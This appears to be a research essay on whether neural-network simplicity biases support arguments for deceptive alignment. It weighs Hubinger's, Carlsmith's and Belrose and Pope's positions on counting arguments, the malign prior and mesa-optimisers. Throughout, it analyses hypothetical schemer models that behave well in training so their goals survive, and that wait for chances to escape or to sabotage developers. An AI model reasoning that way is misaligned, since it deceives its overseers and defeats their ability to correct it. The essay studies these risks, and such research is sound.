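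A link to program length appears if the parameters work like a program. For example, a machine might read 1,000 random bits, run the program in the first 100, and ignore the rest. The other 900 bits can then take any value, so the program occupies a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all possible strings. A 110-bit program occupies 2⁻¹¹⁰. The unused bits correspond to parameters that don't matter, and the program's length determines how many there are.

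To apply this to a network, suppose it is large enough to run an interpreter. Let I be the number of bits needed to set the weights that implement the interpreter and to stop all the other weights from interfering. Then any function with a K-bit program that the network has time to run gets a probability of at least

$$2^{-(K+I)}$$

This gives the missing lower bound, but the interpreter term I could easily be millions of bits in a large network, because random weights keep sending signals unless something blocks them. Functions that the network computes directly, without an interpreter, could be vastly more probable. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq published posts linking singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory, also for a Bayesian learner. Such a link applies to SGD only to the extent that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling.

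### Programs with errors in them

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) work out the geometry for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers usually used to define Kolmogorov complexity. A machine's code is a list of discrete entries, so one code normally can't change gradually into another. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries, which puts all the codes into one continuous space. A second machine then runs the code for a fixed number of steps and sometimes misreads an entry.

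Let wᵢ be the amount of error in entry i. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the output wrong for input x. Near a correct code, the loss behaves, to second order, like

$$H(w) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\, w_i\Big)^2\right]$$

where the average is over inputs. An entry that never affects the output drops out of the sum. If two entries always affect the output in the same way, errors in them aren't independent either, and Murfet and Troiani claim that typical codes contain a great deal of such overlap.

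Two machines that compute the same function can therefore have different geometry, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to the other. A prior over functions can't distinguish between them. But the learner's preference isn't for shorter code, because all the machines in this setting have the same alphabet and number of states, so their codes have the same length.

A small calculation shows that redundancy matters instead. Suppose a code has three important entries and the loss is the square of the probability of a wrong output. If all three entries must be right, that probability is about w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and λ is 3/2. If the entries are three copies of the same information and the machine takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only when at least two copies fail, so the probability is about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃, and λ is 3/4. With 10,000 examples, the learner favours the redundant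 code by a factor of about 1,000. Murfet and Troiani prove upper limits on λ for machines that correct their own errors as they run.

These theorems assume a fixed number of steps and a finite set of inputs. They describe a Bayesian learner that searches over Turing machines, so applying them to SGD on neural networks would require two further results that nobody has proved.

### Building the preference in

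Shaw and colleagues instead built the preference for short programs into the training objective. Their proof constructs a transformer whose weights act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, with the program held in extra input tokens. The number of layers grows with the time limit, and the length of the input grows with the memory limit. They choose a prior over weights that penalizes each program by its length in bits and gives zero probability to all weights outside this construction.

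The proof also works for less restrictive priors, as long as they penalize each program by at most its length plus a constant. In every case, someone has to choose the prior. The theorem shows that a designer can give a transformer a preference close to bounded Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't show that transformers have this preference under the usual loss and random starting weights.

The guarantee also concerns the minimum of the objective, however it is found, and holds only up to a constant. Shaw and colleagues add that imitating a Turing machine makes poor use of many of a transformer's strengths, such as processing many positions at once. In their parity experiment, ordinary optimisers failed to find the short solution even under the new objective, which suggests that search would remain a problem after the objective was corrected.

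### Which claims survive

The experiments refute the claim that gradient training reliably finds the shortest program that fits the data. Gradient training fails on large parities, and it can lead a network away from a perfect solution it started with. The experiments also refute the claim that all neural networks strongly favour compressible functions. Even for networks that obey the bound, f having a shorter program than g does not imply that f is more probable than g.

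Large models may still have a preference that roughly follows program length in some natural programming language, at least when the differences in length are large and the programs run quickly. Zhou and colleagues' results with RASP-L, a small language whose operations match a transformer's, suggest this. Establishing such a preference would require proving or measuring a floor whose constant is small compared with the differences in program length, and then showing that the floor holds for training.

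The evidence supports a weaker claim, that ReLU networks with ordinary random weights give far more probability to functions that are compressible or smooth in the input encoding they receive. It also suggests that training on plenty of clean data largely preserves this preference. A large difference between two functions on a measure that researchers have tested on the architecture in question is some evidence about which one training will find, but a difference of a few dozen bits in the length of the Python programs that compute them is not.

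## Which alignment arguments assume a known simplicity bias?

Several well-known arguments about the goals of future AI systems contain a premise about what training prefers. Pessimists mostly assume a preference for short descriptions. Optimists assume a preference for smooth functions or for shallow computation. The experiments support some of these preferences in small networks, but they rarely compare goals, and the arguments are about goals. (Other arguments for scheming count the possible goals or follow the route that training takes, and they raise separate questions.)

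### A schemer can have any goal

Evan Hubinger makes the most detailed case that a simplicity bias leads to scheming, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He imagines training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly. The first has the developers' goal built in. The second has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. The third is a schemer, which has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training doesn't change it. Because all three behave identically in training, the inductive bias determines which one training produces.

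Hubinger considers a world with strong path dependence and one with almost none. He leans slightly towards the second, and cites grokking and the match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. If the route doesn't matter, his argument goes like this:

1. Every model that does well in training understands the world, including what its developers want.
2. A model consists of a world model, a procedure for achieving goals and a goal, and its complexity is roughly the sum of theirs.
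3. The world model and the procedure are essentially the same in all three kinds of model, so only the goals differ in complexity.
4. A non-schemer's goal has to specify what the developers want, or exactly where to find it. A schemer's goal can be the simplest long-term goal there is.
5. (About training) Of the models that do equally well, training produces the simplest.
6. So if what the developers want is complex enough, training produces a schemer.

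Hubinger calls a model simplest when the code for its algorithm is shortest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developers' goal takes 400 bits to write out, a reliable instruction for finding it takes 60, and the simplest long-term goal, which the schemer has, takes 20. Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so the schemer is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable as the model that looks up the developers' goal. If it took ten extra bits to halve the probability, the schemer would be only 16 times as probable. The simplicity-bias bound also allows a simple function to have a very low probability, so the schemer might be less probable than the other model.

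Hubinger hedges the argument. He calls inductive biases poorly understood and says he analyses simplicity and speed because they are the only ones he feels fairly confident about, though there are certainly others. He doubts that real models will divide neatly into three parts. He also leaves open how large the schemer's advantage is, or how many "bits underwater" developers start. He thinks something like ensembling (combining several models) might overcome a 10-bit advantage, but a 10,000-bit advantage may require developers to change training fundamentally.

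### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate this advantage. He starts with the cost of representing a concept like honesty in a model with a trillion parameters. If the model uses at most 1% of its parameters for concepts of this kind, and knows at least 10,000 of them, then each takes at most about a million parameters:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

A schemer whose goal takes a single parameter would save just under a million, or about a millionth of the total.

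Even this is too generous, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to pass for honest. Both kinds of model already have the concept in their world models, so the goal only has to point to it. Carlsmith pictures the world model as a numbered database with the simpler concepts first. If "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, is entry 125,355, writing their numbers takes 4 bits and 17 bits. If the database has 2⁵⁰ entries, about a quadrillion, 50 bits can point to any of them. So pointing to a typical non-schemer's goal should take at most about 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest goal. At one parameter per bit, that's one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

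Carlsmith doesn't want to rely much on the database picture. His estimate also applies only to goals the model already stores as a single concept. If the developers' goal combines ten concepts, the ten addresses could take up to 500 bits.

Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on why training prefers simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a compact algorithm frees parameters for improving performance, but 50 extra parameters in a trillion can't improve it much. Under the Solomonoff prior, however, 50 bits make one goal about 10¹⁵ times as probable as another. So the same estimate makes Hubinger's argument either very weak or nearly decisive. To tell which, we would need to know how much each extra bit lowers a function's probability in a large trained model, and the experiments on small networks don't show this.

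Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith compares the 50 bits with the unknown constant in the invariance theorem. Even if that constant were only 124 bits, two languages would be guaranteed to agree on which of two goals is simpler only if the gap exceeded 248 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a goal with a 50-bit advantage in one language is also simpler in another. This is a worst-case bound, and two models that share a world model and differ only in a short address might keep their order in most reasonable languages. But someone would still have to show that the advantage exists in the "language" that matters here, the way a particular network stores and uses its concepts.

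Carlsmith points out that a strict preference for the simplest goal also leads to an odd prediction. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers with that goal, even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. Most stories about schemers instead give them goals related to their training, such as getting gold things for the rest of time. We could explain such goals by supposing that concepts become easier to point to when they matter in training. But the developers' goal and the reward also matter in training, so they should become easier to point to, which would shrink the schemer's advantage.

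Carlsmith also sees a tension with the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goal. If training simplifies goals whatever the model does, a model whose goal isn't the simplest will lose it anyway, so it has less reason to scheme. Hubinger answered that such a model would reason about which kind of model training favours, rather than how its behaviour affects its own future. Carlsmith doubts this helps a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest.

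### A schemer has to find the developers' goal too

To behave well in training, a schemer has to know what its developers want, which seems to cancel the saving. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the schemer's own goal, p the number needed to point to the developers' goal, and r the number needed for any extra machinery that leads from one to the other. The world model and the general procedure are the same on both sides of the comparison, so they drop out.

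| How the schemer knows what the developers want | Schemer | Non-schemer that points to the developers' goal |
|---|---|---|
| It stores a pointer | g + p + r | p |
| It works it out when needed | g + r | p |

If the schemer stores a pointer, it is always the more complex model. Hubinger holds that it doesn't need to store one. When an audience member objected that a schemer must be more complex, he replied that it works out the developers' goal as it runs. The result is then in the network's activations (its temporary signals), not its weights. This makes the schemer slower but no more complex.

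However, if a schemer can find the answer by querying its world model with a short question, such as "what is this training process trying to get me to do?", a non-schemer can use the same query and have the goal of doing whatever the answer is. Then p is small too. Hubinger's response would be that such short instructions go wrong. "Do what this person says" and "increase the number stored in this computer" may agree for much of training, but they conflict as soon as the developers change the number but not the person's instructions. The non-schemer's pointer therefore has to be precise enough to be right in every training situation, while the schemer corrects its own mistakes because it is trying to do well on whatever the test is.

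The dispute depends on whether a short description can specify the developers' goal in every training situation. If so, a schemer is barely simpler than a model that pursues that goal. Otherwise, it's hard to see how the schemer could identify the goal so reliably from its world model without a lot of reasoning for each new case. Such reasoning is possible, but it takes time, and a non-schemer that wants to find out what its developers want could do it too.

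Carlsmith also compares schemers with models that just want reward on the current task, which aren't what the developers wanted either. These models have to work out what earns reward, as schemers do, but they don't need a long-term goal or the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour. Hubinger thinks such models are unlikely because the reward signal is complex to specify in terms of the model's picture of the world. Carlsmith isn't convinced that r is zero, because reasoning about when to stop behaving well might need parameters of its own, especially if the model's goals aren't cleanly separate from the rest of it.

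### Speed

Hubinger concedes that a speed bias would favour non-schemers. A model that has the developers' goal can act on it directly. A schemer first has to reason that behaving well now will help it achieve its own goal later, and that reasoning takes extra computation on every task.

Hubinger doesn't expect speed bias to help much, because he thinks developers will move away from it to get better models. His evidence is double descent, in which a model's error on new data often falls, rises to a peak, then falls again as the model gets larger. The peak tends to come at the size where the model can first fit its training data perfectly. Hubinger shows this for language models trained to translate. He reasons that a strong speed bias would select the smallest model that fits the data, and that this model does worst. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, not a speed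 prior.

The curve doesn't separate speed from simplicity, though. A smaller network does less computation but also has fewer parameters, so the result is equally evidence against a preference for algorithms that use few parameters, which is one meaning of "simple". A preference for small weights could also explain the second fall. Setting a larger network's extra weights to zero turns it into the smaller one, so the smallest weight norm that fits the data can't rise as the network grows. Hubinger makes a testable prediction that the peak should disappear if models became available in order of simplicity instead of size, but he cites no experiment that tried this.

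Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation scheming requires. He imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to behave well, the decision takes about 0.1% of its computation. A simpler goal might save a million parameters, which is 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter network. He guesses that the extra computation outweighs this saving. A schemer would need still more computation to look for chances to escape or to quietly sabotage its developers' work.

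The two percentages measure different resources, so we can't compare them without knowing how much each resource contributes to performance. The 0.1% figure also holds only if the model decides afresh for every input. If a model can remember its decision over, say, a million sequential steps of reasoning, ten steps are only 0.001% of the total. Carlsmith mentions memory as a complication, and says that both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training.

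### Learned optimisers

Hubinger's argument starts from a model that already pursues a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a reason why training might produce such a model. It defines a "mesa-optimizer" as a learned model that itself performs optimisation, searching for actions that score well on an internal objective. One of its arguments goes as follows:

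1. Some tasks require very complex behaviour.
2. A search procedure with an objective is a short description of such behaviour.
3. (About training) Training favours learned algorithms of low complexity.
4. So on these tasks, training tends to produce learned optimisers.

The paper illustrates this with a single long maze. Suppose the maze has 10,000 junctions with two ways to go at each. A list of the correct turns takes about 10,000 bits. A 300-character program that searches for a path through any maze takes about 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. If training prefers the shorter description, it may find a model that can solve all mazes, even though the model was trained on only one.

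*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* limits this claim. It calls a learned optimiser more plausible if training looks for the program with the shortest source code, but says it's less clear how far this holds for realistic training methods. It also gives a reason that needs no extra preference for simplicity. A model of limited size has to compress its behaviour to perform well, just as Carlsmith's compact algorithms free up parameters. That pressure is weak if the model has plenty of room to spare. The paper also argues that search adapts better to varied environments, and this argument doesn't depend on description length.

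The length of a search program's source code is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs to run the search. A program contains the repeated step of a search once, inside a loop, but a plain layered network uses each weight only once per input, so it needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition. If a step takes 1,000 parameters, repeating it 50 times takes 50,000. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, but within one layer it does so in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of another. It does loop when it writes text and reads its own output, and recurrent or looped networks have a loop built in. The same preference for few parameters could therefore favour search in one architecture and penalise it in another.

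Search is also slow, so *inner search processes are not compute efficient* suggests that gradient descent may find other kinds of goal-directed behaviour instead, like that of a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and reacts. It predicts that the simplicity bias will be decisive mainly where there are no shortcuts, as in randomised mazes, because search then needs little or no extra computation. Search is less favoured in the single fixed maze, where a network can memorise the route and follow it with very little computation.

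Even if training produces a search procedure, its objective could be the one the developers wanted. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* explains why a simplicity bias would lead to deception partly by claiming that many short programs are powerful optimisers with very simple objectives, and that they can use vast amounts of computation. This claim is plausible for a prior that ignores running time, but an ordinary network can't run a program whose power comes from running for a very long time.

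### The malign prior

The purest version of this worry concerns the Solomonoff prior itself. Belrose and Pope, whose objections to scheming come up below, trace much of the literature on scheming back to Paul Christiano's speculations about it. The argument is roughly this:

1. (About the predictor) The predictor weights programs by length alone, whatever their running time.
2. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple physics, in which intelligent beings eventually evolve.
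3. Some of these beings realise that a predictor is using their universe's output, and want to influence it. They output correct predictions until it matters, and then output whatever serves their ends.
4. Together, programs of this kind have enough weight to compete with the program that really describes the data.
5. So the beings control some of the predictor's important predictions.

This argument is about an ideal predictor, not about training, so its premise about weights is true by definition. Its weak point is that nobody can compute how much weight the malign programs have.

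The main reply is that enough data removes the problem, because Solomonoff's method has a performance guarantee. Suppose a deterministic program of K bits generates the data. All programs together start with a weight of at most 1, and the true program starts with at least 2^−K. Whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, programs with more than half of the remaining weight get that bit wrong and drop out. Each such error at least halves the remaining weight, which can never fall below the weight of the true program. The predictor can therefore make at most K such errors, however long it runs.

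This limits how much total influence the malign programs can have, but not when they use it. A program that predicts a trillion bits correctly keeps all its weight until its first error, and a single error might be enough if the stakes are high. K is also unknown, so we can't tell how much data would be enough. The reply is strongest if no single prediction matters very much.

The dispute matters less for neural networks, because a network can't simulate a universe for long enough that intelligent life evolves in it. Carlsmith mentions a version of the argument in which an unlimited search for the shortest program finds a simulated schemer, and he doubts that such arguments should get much weight. Training could still produce a model that reasons about its own situation, but that would depend on the model's abilities and what it learned, and the Solomonoff prior is little help in estimating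 how likely it is.

### The 2023 exchange

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, September 2023) argued against a moratorium on AI research. In the comments, Belrose wrote that networks favour simple functions, meaning something like low-frequency ones, and that this was if anything good news for alignment. Hubinger strongly disagreed, writing that essentially all of his hope for networks' inductive biases came from their "not being like an actual simplicity prior". He cited the malign-prior argument for the theoretical case and his own talk for real networks. Belrose replied that "simplicity" in the original comment never meant the Solomonoff prior, and that it would be a shock if the networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

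So Hubinger, a leading pessimist, and Belrose, a leading optimist, both doubted that networks prefer the shortest program. Hubinger's doubt is consistent with his talk, where the main consideration against schemers is a speed bias, which the Solomonoff prior lacks. The two disagreed about where the actual bias leads. They also used "simple" for different properties, which can rank functions in opposite orders, as parity shows.

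### Smooth functions and shallow networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They object that "simple" is ambiguous in the argument for schemers, and that on one reading it just means "likely", much like Carlsmith's trivial simplicity.

They also parody the argument for schemers. Outside its training data, a network that overfits can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer, whereas a network that generalises has to do something complex. By the same logic, training should produce networks that overfit, but it usually doesn't.

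The parody fails, though, if training prefers short programs. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a table of the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. A program that gives the right answer on those examples and a constant everywhere else must contain either that table or a rule for addition plus a list of the cases where it applies. A program that always adds is much shorter. A schemer doesn't need separate rules for different cases, because in Hubinger's picture it always pursues the same goal and behaves differently only because its opportunities differ.

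Belrose and Pope go on to argue that what we know about inductive biases counts against scheming. One of their arguments is about frequency:

1. (About training) Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little.
2. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape.
3. So training disfavours schemers.

The experiments on frequency and sensitivity support the premise about training. But as the flower-shaped curve showed, which inputs count as similar depends on how the network represents them. A cue that looks subtle to a reader may cause a large change in a model's internal signals. A good language model changes its answer completely when "not" is added to a question. Developers also train models to react to small details, for example to refuse a request when one phrase shows that the user means harm.

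A smooth function can also change a lot over a long distance. If a network's output can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance between inputs, it can still go from −1 to +1 between inputs that are 20 units apart. A situation in which a model could escape may be very different from anything in its training data, so smoothness near those data wouldn't rule out different behaviour in that situation. Using a bias toward low-frequency functions as evidence against scheming would require measuring these distances in the model's own representation.

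The other argument is about depth:

1. (About training) Deep networks are in effect ensembles of shallower ones.
2. Scheming seems to involve chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard to implement in a shallow network.
3. So training disfavours schemers.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the chains are. Carlsmith guesses that deciding to behave well takes at least ten steps, which might be too many for a very shallow network but not for one that can carry out thousands in sequence. A language model can also write down intermediate results and continue from them, which allows much longer chains than a single pass through its layers. And a model that can plan a long project for its developers already handles chains of this kind, so for the argument to hold, shallowness would have to make scheming difficult without making such planning difficult.

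Belrose and Pope present both arguments "very briefly" and say they will treat inductive biases in more detail in a later post. Their premises about training are easier to test than a preference for the shortest program, because we can measure frequency and depth in an actual network. As with Hubinger's argument, the hard part is inferring a preference among goals from a preference among functions. Two models with different goals can give the same outputs on every training input, so we would need to know which is smoother or shallower on all other inputs.

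## Do the arguments survive without a simplicity bias?

Some arguments for scheming don't assume a bias toward short programs, so doubts about the simplicity bias don't refute them. They are based instead on the number of goals compatible with good behaviour in training, on how a model's early goals develop into its later ones, or on the idea that parameters are a scarce resource. But each relies on some other claim about training, and the evidence for those claims is thin.

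### More goals for schemers

Carlsmith explains the counting argument with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. Training scores the model on one episode at a time, such as a single game. Four kinds of model could score very well:

1. A model that wants gold coins in the current episode, as its developers intended.
2. A model that wants something that almost always comes with them, such as gold objects in general when every gold object in training is a coin.
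3. A model that wants the reward for the current episode.
4. A schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and behaves well in order to get it later.

A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. A schemer can score well with many different goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, as long as behaving well now helps it get more of what it wants later. So among the possible models that score well, schemers outnumber non-schemers. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore produce a schemer, other things equal.

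Carlsmith doubts this last step, because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people still build cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal (his illustrative number), and that one gradient step can halve the set of candidates. Then 100 steps, a small number for a large training run, are enough to overcome the ratio. But the halving has to favour non-schemers. If both kinds of model earn the same reward, only something else, such as the inductive bias, can separate them.

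He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help. Someone who doesn't know what Bob likes might reasonably divide their probability among cuisines instead of among restaurants.

Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. The number of goals still matters. A model could also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but he wouldn't give that possibility the same weight, since so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal, but it is his actual reason for taking scheming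 seriously.

### A parody with 992 sums

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

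Their example is the network from the last section that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that give the right answer on all 992 training problems is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

If we picked one of these functions at random, it would get about 5,000 of the other 100 million sums right, or 0.005%, but the real network generalised to new sums. Wider networks also usually do better, whereas the parody implies that they should do worse because they can express more bad functions.

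Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks lay close to its solution in parameter space.

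The parody refutes any argument that goes straight from "most functions that fit the data have property X" to "training will find a function with property X". Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails in the same way, because there are also many ways to overfit and still do well in training.

### Indifference about what?

Belrose and Pope blame both errors on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. It fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since a die almost never stops on a corner. And if we count only two outcomes, "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50%.

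One of the paradoxes they mention is Bertrand's. It concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
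| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method applies indifference to something different, and they give three different answers. The probability of a schemer likewise depends on what we are indifferent between. If we are indifferent between Carlsmith's four kinds of model, it is 1/4. If we are indifferent between "schemer" and "non-schemer", it is 1/2. If we are indifferent between individual goals, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for each non-schemer goal, a schemer is practically certain.

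Defenders of counting can object that this proves too much. Nobody thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligent AI would devote itself to collecting stamps, so ignorance about its goals can't justify 50% odds on every claim about them. They can add that nearly any natural way of measuring the space of goals gives a small share to the goals we would like. But this second point infers a probability from a count of possible measures, and inferring probabilities from counts is the step in dispute. A small share of the possibilities is also weak evidence of what a selection process will produce. Of all DNA sequences that could build an animal as clever as a mouse, presumably very few would give it legs, but evolution often produces clever animals with legs.

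Bertrand's question has a definite answer once we know how the chord is chosen. With neural networks we already know the procedure, since developers choose the random starting weights, the data and the optimiser, but we can't calculate how often it produces a schemer.

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a restricted version of the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, we may be indifferent only about the first. On this view, someone could be indifferent about goals but not about functions, because an AI's goal explains its behaviour. This would rule out the parody without ruling out the counting argument.

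Belrose and Pope reply that an AI has no goal underneath its behaviour, and that saying it has one just describes a pattern in what it does. They also doubt that training would produce a model with a separate slot for its goal, since a network that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. Even an explicit internal objective might not guide behaviour as we would expect. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to pick a plan for blackmailing the hospital's managers.

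Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see that the ticket will get them there. If an AI plans in this way, its goal is more than a description of its behaviour. He seems right, but this doesn't justify counting goals. Training explains the goals, so under Huemer's rule we would apply indifference to something earlier in the explanation, such as the starting weights.

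### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied to the parody that we should count algorithms or parameter settings rather than functions, and that a proper count predicts that networks generalise.

If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, a program for addition that takes 300 bits (an invented figure) comes up with a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, whatever bits follow it. A stored table needs about 14,000 bits of right answers to fit the training data, so coin flips produce one that fits with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. That is the combined probability of all such tables, which are numerous because their remaining entries can be anything. Choosing bits at random therefore favours addition, even though choosing at random among functions would favour memorising.

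Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, calls the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin". Suppose 20 bits of a model's program specify its goal, and only one of the 2²⁰ possible settings means "be helpful", while every other setting makes the model a schemer. Schemers then outnumber helpful models by about a million to one. A helpful model's program has to specify all 20 bits, but almost any setting produces a schemer, so a schemer's program is effectively 20 bits shorter. The simplicity argument counts each bit as a factor of two, so it gives the same ratio.

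The parody doesn't refute this version. The training data rules out most tables because they give wrong answers to the training problems, but it doesn't rule out a schemer with a randomly chosen goal, which works out what its developers want and gives the right answers. Byrnes stresses that this assumes a model that can already plan far ahead and deceive people. He says that agents like the one that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin are nowhere near that capable, and he isn't sure that scheming is a good way to think about today's best language models. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if such scheming isn't a realistic option. He also accepts that the extra computation scheming requires counts against it, though perhaps only very slightly.

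However, this defence depends on the simplicity premise again. Choosing bits by coin flips gives each program the same weight as the Solomonoff prior does, and nothing shows that gradient training has that prior. Anyone who defends the counting argument this way must also defend the inference from short programs to trained networks.

Counting parameter settings would be more relevant, because training starts from random parameters. In his exchange with Hubinger, Belrose suggested using as a prior the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to draw a conclusion about something like deception from such a prior. He also thinks we don't yet understand parameter space well enough to count over it effectively. We would need to know how many parameter settings implement each kind of model, which is much harder than listing goals.

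### The weights do the work

Another commenter on the essay asked what the counting contributes once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. Let N be the number of models of each kind that do well in training, and let w be the average probability that training produces a particular one of them. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s \, w_s}{N_n \, w_n}$$

Suppose again that schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If training is 2⁹⁰ times as likely to produce a particular non-schemer as a particular schemer, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of a schemer. If that ratio is 2¹¹⁰, the odds are about a thousand to one against. We would have to know the ratio to within a few powers of two, and nobody has measured it even roughly.

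The same commenter gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly all possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 0.6. A defender replied that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their probability, and that under every reasonable weighting most of the total goes to goals we don't want. This may be true, but the argument now depends on the weights. The coin-collecting agent is some evidence against a sweeping version of the defender's claim. Many strange rules would have fitted the few per cent of levels where the coin was somewhere else, but including those levels largely fixed the problem.

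### Uncertainty as a reason for concern

Carlsmith doesn't claim to know the weights, and he thinks our ignorance is itself a reason to worry. In his answer to Belrose and Pope, he accepts that the hazy argument would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had checked, but he doesn't consider that a mistake. By analogy, if we had expected Bob to go to the cinema because his town has far more cinemas than golf courses, and he went golfing instead, we still wouldn't have learned much about where he eats.

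Carlsmith says he would happily set the counting argument aside if we knew why networks generalise and had evidence that the same cause makes them avoid scheming. But the most obvious candidate for that cause is a preference for simple functions, which is also the basis for arguing that training favours schemers, since they can have simpler goals.

He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give each resident about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the murderer. That estimate seems sensible even though nobody designed the town to work like a die.

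This is a good reason not to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't tell us how likely scheming is. "Substantial" could mean 2% or 50%, and the answer depends on how we group the outcomes, just as it does with the chords. Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods and long real-world tasks to train a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He bases that figure on many considerations besides the count.

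### From a proxy goal to a long-term goal

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* also contains an argument for a world in which the route that training takes matters a great deal. Hubinger sets simplicity and speed aside and asks which changes to a model would raise its performance fastest:

1. Early in training, a model learns proxies, goals that roughly match what its developers want.
2. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training and what its developers are trying to get it to do.
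3. It then knows more about how to do well than its proxies lead it to use.
4. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal closes this gap. A model that wants gold coins for the rest of time has a reason to do exactly what training rewards until it is free to collect them.
5. After that, its performance no longer depends on what its goal is, so training stops correcting the goal.

Training could close the gap in other ways. It could improve the proxy until it is perfect, but each improvement brings less benefit than the last, and Hubinger expects the model to learn about its training before its proxies are right. Training could also make the model care about whatever its developers want, but it would have to specify exactly where to find that out. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple rule for finding its mother, but the rule fails if it sees a person first. Hubinger thinks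 both routes are long, while extending a goal in time is one small change that brings the full benefit at once.

Carlsmith takes this story seriously but questions whether gradient descent could make the change. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward, rather than testing how well a finished schemer does. Suppose a model can either grab one coin now, which lowers its reward in training, or behave well and get an expected 50 coins later. Let γ be the weight it gives a later coin relative to one now. If it always takes the option it values more, it behaves well only when 50γ is greater than 1. Raising γ from 0 to 0.001 doesn't change its behavior, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't push γ any higher.

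Now suppose the model chooses at random, with better options more likely, and behaves well with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(50\gamma - 1)}}$$

At γ = 0 this is 26.9%, at γ = 0.001 it is 27.9%, and at γ = 0.1 it is 98.2%. Each small increase in γ now raises the reward, so gradient descent can keep increasing γ. The objection therefore depends on how the model makes its choices. The example also assumes that the model already calculates how many coins good behaviour would earn it later. If training has to build that reasoning too, the change needed is much larger.

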